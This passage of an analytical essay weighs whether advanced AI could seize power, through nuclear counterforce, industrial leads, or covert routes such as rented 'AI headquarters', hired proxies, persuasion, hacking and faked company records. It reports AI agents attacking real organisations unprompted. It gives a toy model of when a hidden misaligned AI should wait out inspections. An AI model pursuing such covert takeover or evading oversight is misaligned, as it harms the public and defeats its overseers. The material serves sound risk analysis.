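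These delays partly reflect small orders, and a government that had spent heavily for years would face shorter delays. Necessity also produces cheaper designs. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, far too much to use against the cheap long-range drones that Russia launches by the hundreds. Ukrainian firms therefore developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. A superintelligence might find many such substitutes, but its enemies would look for them too.

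### Finding every warhead

Unlike Iraq, Russia and China can threaten to destroy Washington. They are protected by a secure second strike: enough of their nuclear weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove this protection. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones to sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. But more than half were slow drones, and the defenders had hours of warning.

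Technology and national security specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani responded to this kind of claim in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed the details in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches.

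| Target | How AI could help the attacker | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data, and follow submarines with underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, keep submarines near home |
| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images quickly and narrow the area to bomb | Use nets and decoys, drive faster, attack satellites |
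| Launch orders | Find flaws in the software | Run separate networks, bury command posts 700 metres deep, give submarine captains sealed orders |
| Missiles in flight | Tell warheads from decoys, design cheaper interceptors | Add warheads and decoys, or deliver bombs by sea or by smuggling |

Submarines are the hardest target, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, sound bends and scatters as it travels through the ocean, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. But the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because those submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

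An attacker has to succeed against all of these targets at the same time. Suppose the enemy has 110 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only about a third of the time, because 0.99¹¹⁰ is 0.33. If missile defence also stops 90% of the warheads that survive, the chance that none gets through rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. The example favours the attacker, since a surviving submarine would launch many warheads. The chances also may not be independent, because a decoy that fools the AI once could fool it everywhere.

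Nobody could rehearse an attack on all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. A general can practise sinking one submarine but not all of them at once, and probing the enemy's real launch network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese warhead is. A superintelligence's report might well be correct, but the president would have no way to check it.

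James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, reaches the same conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that a defender can make some choices by flipping coins in private, which no intelligence can predict without information about the flips. If missile defence became perfect, nuclear states could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. He concludes that even an attacker with swarms of AI-guided drones could not safely invade a country that could still destroy a few of the attacker's cities. He grants that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat these defences, though nuclear weapons would then probably not be the main concern.

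Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 supports both sides. Ukrainian agents hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to destroy nuclear-capable bombers. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* stresses that Russia's threat of a nuclear response to such attacks did not stop Ukraine. The attack makes Aschenbrenner's sabotage drones more plausible. But parked bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to find, the preparations reportedly took 18 months, and many bombers survived. A country could also smuggle in a nuclear bomb in much the same way.

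### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

The best case against Winter-Levy and Lalwani is Pimpale's argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that nuclear weapons have been protected by the expense of destroying them all, not by physics. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of that cost is for engineers, lawyers and paperwork. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles would need only small warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might find it easier to order.

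Some of Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. He cites two rocket companies that spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration. If AI did all of that for free and the other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of parts and assembly. Pimpale thinks it could, since a navigation sensor that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But much of the difference pays for testing, which is partly physical work.

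Pimpale's example of missile defence requires an even larger saving. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side firing missiles has the advantage. Pimpale supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only make the two cost the same, even if the enemy used no decoys. His argument is most persuasive for an attacker who has already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles and so needs far fewer interceptors. Each part of the attack could be imperfect if the other parts caught what it missed.

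Two scholars warned as early as 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Warheads have since become more accurate and satellites better, but no country has tried a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do allow for temporary windows of vulnerability. If AI suddenly let a country interpret data it already collected, its rivals might not notice for some time, whereas they would almost certainly notice thousands of new satellites or sensors. A very fast improvement in AI could therefore open a window before anyone had built new hardware.

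Academics and governments also disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Many scholars think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is pointless if the other 10% can ruin the attacker. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so limiting the damage is worth a great deal. An AI that could limit the damage but not prevent it would matter much more under the American view.

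Rivals might act out of fear before the new technology worked. They could build more warheads, or launch at the first sign of an attack instead of waiting to confirm it. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

Deterrence also works differently against an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI has no cities to lose and might not care about anyone else's. A government could threaten the computers and power stations the AI needs, but it might not know where they are, or might find them on its own territory.

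### Weapons that appear suddenly

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon as one of five national security problems that advanced AI could cause. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gives the example of an AI so good at hacking that its first strike leaves the enemy unable to hack back. Software needs no factory, so this is the decisive weapon most likely to arrive quickly. But an attacker would still have to turn hours or days of confusion into something lasting, such as occupied territory or a surrender. Against a nuclear power, the strike might only give the attacker time to look for submarines.

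Mitre's second problem is a slower shift in the balance of power. He cites historical research suggesting that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. Armies have to reorganise around a new weapon, and the country that invents it can easily be slower to do so than its rival. Fearon considers neither problem likely enough to justify an all-out arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more about small groups using AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

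Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that superior weapons do not guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. This evidence applies mainly to attackers who want a population to accept a new government and who limit the harm they do. An AI that did not care whether people lived would have fewer reasons for restraint, although it would lose the labour of anyone it killed.

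### What a two-year industrial lead is worth

Binder writes that if automated industry doubles its output every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The arithmetic is correct, and the advantage lasts as long as both sides keep doubling at the same pace. It would be very large in a war of attrition.

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how a numerical advantage affects losses in battle. If two equally good forces can all shoot at one another, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant throughout the battle. A force of 4,000 that fights 1,000 to the finish therefore ends with √(4,000² − 1,000²), or about 3,870, a loss of about 3%. If terrain or fortifications force them to fight one at a time, the larger side still wins but loses 1,000, a quarter of its strength.

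However, in the typical case of Binder's own model, the first doubling of output takes 4.3 years. Two years in, the leader would have only about 40% more output than a rival that had not yet started. The fourfold advantage would appear several years later.

The figure also applies only if both sides start with equal output, but China's manufacturing output is about 1.7 times America's. If the United States completed two more doublings than China, it would have about 2.4 times China's production instead of four times. If China completed two more, it would have nearly seven times America's.

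Binder's estimate holds technology fixed, so it describes more of today's weapons, not better ones. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double, but part of that growth normally comes from better methods. A country that doubled its output by copying its present factories would have twice as many tanks, all of today's design. If its AIs were also doing research, the leader would probably have better designs too, but because of the research rather than the higher output.

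Distance also reduces the value of superior numbers. Quadrupling production would help an army fighting across a land border far more than one fighting across an ocean, because ships and ports limit how much of the output can arrive.

Against nuclear weapons, the value of an industrial lead depends mostly on Pimpale's ratio of the cost of stopping a missile to the cost of building one. If both sides spend the same share of their output on the contest, a country with four times its rival's production could keep up as long as the ratio was no higher than four to one. At today's ratio in his example, ten to one, it would lose the race, but if AI made the costs equal, it would win easily. Until then, a rival needs only a few dozen surviving warheads to deter it. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still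 cannot make it give up its bombs.

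## Could an AI take power with what already exists?

An AI wouldn't need better weapons than every army if the people and machines in those armies already did what it wanted. Some writers therefore think an AI could take power with today's technology or something close to it. It would start with money, hired workers and stolen access to computers, and later use the weapons that governments had put under its control. Such a takeover wouldn't depend on nanotechnology or on designs that work on the first try, but it would require many people to cooperate, knowingly or not, and they might stop.

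### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes AIs are no smarter than skilled people but can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that they work together and want to overthrow humanity.

He then estimates how many copies could run. He supposes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

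Both of Karnofsky's inputs are guesses, and the result depends on the ratio between them. If training took only 10²⁸ calculations, the same arithmetic would give three million copies. They would still outnumber the American armed forces, but as a group they would be closer in size to a very large company than to a rival civilisation.

Karnofsky compares these AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. Unlike those humans, the AIs would run on servers in buildings that people own, so people could switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects the AIs to get around it by acquiring what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers safely, do research and eventually build robots. Human allies could buy it in their own names, so it would look like an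 ordinary business. Alternatively, the AIs could break into their own company's systems and fake the records, so that they seemed to be working for the company while they used its servers for themselves.

He thinks the authorities might hesitate to attack the AIs' headquarters even if they found it, as they hesitate to attack small countries that could do a lot of damage in return. But small countries have borders, armies and diplomatic recognition, which a rented warehouse lacks. Local police could raid it in a morning unless the AIs already had powerful allies or dangerous weapons, so the AIs would have to keep it secret until they could defend it.

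Limiting the number of AIs might not remove the danger. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere". If people used only a small part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, a single escaped AI could rent some of the rest and multiply with little competition.

### Money and hired people

Money would be the easiest resource for an AI to get. It could trade, sell software or steal. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single theft. Trading alone would probably not make an AI richer than a large state. Jane Street, one of the world's most successful trading firms, earned $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, while the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its armed forces.

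An AI can't legally own property, so people would have to hold its accounts and sign its leases. Banks also check their customers' identities and can stop payments. In 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped all but $81 million, which disappeared with local help, mostly through casinos in the Philippines.

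An AI with money could hire people who never meet their employer, as criminals and spies already do. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old British man, had been in touch with the Russian mercenary group Wagner through the messaging app Telegram. The arson shows that a distant employer can get a building burned down cheaply. But the police arrested Earl within weeks, and the fire gave Russia no control over anything in London.

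Holding territory or running a weapons plant takes thousands of people who turn up every day and keep quiet. An AI could employ that many only through a business that looked legitimate, and most of the staff would leave or call the police if they learned its real purpose. Karnofsky thinks AIs might also recruit people who knew the purpose, by threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge.

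### How persuasive is AI?

An AI could use persuasion to win some of the loyalty that money can't buy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 19,000 text conversations. On questions of British policy, AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. Of people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as people do.

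The AI also changed what people did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

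AI has now beaten trained persuaders, but this does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. A soldier who joined a coup or an engineer who hid a server would have to keep risking prison for months. Nobody has measured whether an AI could talk many people into that. The experiments paid volunteers to chat with a stranger for about 14 minutes.

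However, a single conversation is a poor model of an assistant that somebody consults every day. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week, and an influence that fades over months might never fade if the user talked to the chatbot daily. Hackenburg and colleagues think that real-world effects may depend mainly on how often people talk to AI.

### Breaking into computers

AI has advanced fastest in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, because it got stuck in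 the office network that came first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the company attack in two of ten attempts, and according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, no model had by then completed the industrial one.

AISI warns that its simulated networks had nobody defending them and that Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

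AI agents have also attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, and found no plan to seize power.

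AISI had an incident of its own during a routine test. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, directed at real people and organisations. AISI knew of no real harm. It also stressed that the public could not buy the versions it was testing, according to the news site SecurityBrief UK.

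All these agents gained access to computers, which falls short of lasting control over anything physical. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three distribution companies. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to most customers within six hours. To keep control of a power station, an attacker would have to keep those workers out. However, this defence depends on staff who know how to run the equipment without computers, and companies may stop training them as automation improves.

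Theft is harder to reverse than sabotage. If an AI copied itself onto computers that nobody suspected, or stole designs and private messages, people could repair every machine they knew about without undoing the theft. The hidden copies would still need electricity and working hardware, and the computers' owners could remove any they found.

### Control that people hand over

People might eventually give an AI much more than it could steal. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, explains how this changes the expected course of a takeover. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's scenario describes what would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He expects companies to build many weaker systems first. By the time an AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, he expects other AIs to have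 either killed everyone in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research.

The first AIs able to take over would then be fairly ordinary ones in a world already full of AI. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world where AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the checking of other AIs, because events happen too quickly for people to follow. Christiano doesn't consider any of this bad in itself, and expects some of it even if things go well. But he argues that if all those systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

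The machines would obey the AI from the start, so this route depends less on human cooperation than the others. People would still have to maintain them until robots could do it, and would supply fuel, spare parts and ammunition, but they would already be doing that work for an army or company they believed was still under human control. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens. Any response they tried would have to go through the same automated system.

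Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the time between AI only doing research and "killer robots everywhere" seems to be less than a year. That seems too fast if the robots must first be built, given Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoid production. It is more plausible for weapons that armies already own. People now pilot most small drones, but a government could put many of its own under AI control by changing their software. No army has yet given AI the kind of general control that Christiano describes.

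### Can people take the power back?

The strongest objection to the idea that an AI could take power by working through people is that they can stop cooperating once they notice what is happening. Banks can freeze accounts, staff can resign and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials including the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow. They formally commanded enormous forces, but the elite troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

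Persuasion also weakens when people notice it. A chatbot changed people's minds less when they knew it was trying to persuade them, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). What people learn seems to matter, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that merely labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

The reply is that a patient AI would not reveal itself until withdrawal had become too difficult. Stalin's rise is another example from Soviet history. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, a job that let him place his supporters in posts around the country. Lenin noticed, and in January 1923 he advised the party to remove him. Party leaders considered this advice in 1924, after Lenin's death, but kept Stalin because he seemed useful and his rivals distrusted one another more than they distrusted him.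 By the end of the decade nobody could remove him.

Suppose a misaligned AI would have a 5% chance of winning if it acted today, rising to 90% over ten years as people gave it more control, and that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody discovers its real goals and retrains it. Waiting ten years would give it a 0.9¹⁰ × 90%, or 31%, chance of winning, so it would do better to wait. If inspectors had a 30% chance of catching it each year, waiting would give it only a 0.7¹⁰ × 90%, or about 2.5%, chance. It would then do better to act at once, although it would probably lose.

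On these assumptions, good inspection helps even when it finds nothing, because it pushes a hostile AI to act while it is still weak. The AI would also have less time than in the example if its developer planned to replace it. Companies now replace their leading models within months, and a model's successor might not share its goals.

An AI that controlled automated weapons would not face the problem that the Soviet coup plotters had in 1991, when troops refused orders. As armies and companies replace people with machines, people become less able to stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate, even if everyone who remains would refuse.

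### What slow conversion would change

If an AI needed years to turn its intelligence into physical power, people would probably see its abilities develop. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would select against any system that held back. Before an AI could develop nanotechnology, an earlier one would be able to do something slightly less impressive. This argument is about an AI's abilities and gives much less assurance about what it wants.

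Researchers would also have more chances to study misaligned systems. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to succeed on the first try that really matters but, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks they can learn from earlier failures, particularly by studying in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour to deceive its developers. Some of this work has begun. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets.

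*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI has reason to do what people want until it can replace them, even if its ultimate goals are bad. Researchers could use those years to improve it or, if necessary, shut it down. On this view, an AI could control people and institutions without nanobots by setting them against one another, but it would still depend on some of them.

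Such a takeover would look much more like the gradual-failure account than like *AGI Ruin*, with minor failures along the way. Christiano's examples include an automated company that runs off with its investors' money and a policing system that seizes resources to stop people from shutting it down. He still thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup that people had little opportunity to resist, so the final step could be sudden even after a long buildup.

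### Why a delay is not enough

Slow conversion would limit what a misaligned AI could do at first, but it would not change the AI's goals, and people could easily waste the extra time. Christiano points out that companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment. If an AI has the wrong goals but does its job well, there is no failure to force an investigation, as there is when a bridge collapses.

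Correcting small failures could make matters worse. Christiano gave the example of an AI that disables a server and is then trained not to. It might learn not to cause harm, or it might learn not to cause harm that people can detect and punish. It would behave equally well in both cases until it could do something that nobody could correct. He said he didn't know which lesson training would teach. He called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of the outcomes he feared at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

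AISI can't retrain the models it tests, so after its own incident it restricted their internet access and began adding real-time monitoring to catch actions outside the test, SecurityBrief UK reports. These measures avoid teaching a model which actions to hide, but they also leave the model itself unchanged.

Having many AIs might not protect people either. In Christiano's account, one misbehaving AI is usually not very dangerous, because the others stop or report it. But if developers train many systems in the same way, the systems may share the same flaw. Each would behave well as long as it expected the others to, but might join a revolt once it thought enough others would. The larger the share of the economy and the armed forces that AIs ran, the fewer of them it would take to start a revolt. The Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence for part of this, since hundreds of agents acted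 together without permission, but they all came from one company and were working on the same test.

By then, a country that ran its power grid, hospitals and air defences on AI would also harm itself by shutting the systems down, and might be unable to do so during a war. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects that some states would try to slow down earlier and would fall behind their rivals economically and militarily. He also thinks reducing people's dependence on such systems would take a deliberate, large-scale effort and might be very expensive.
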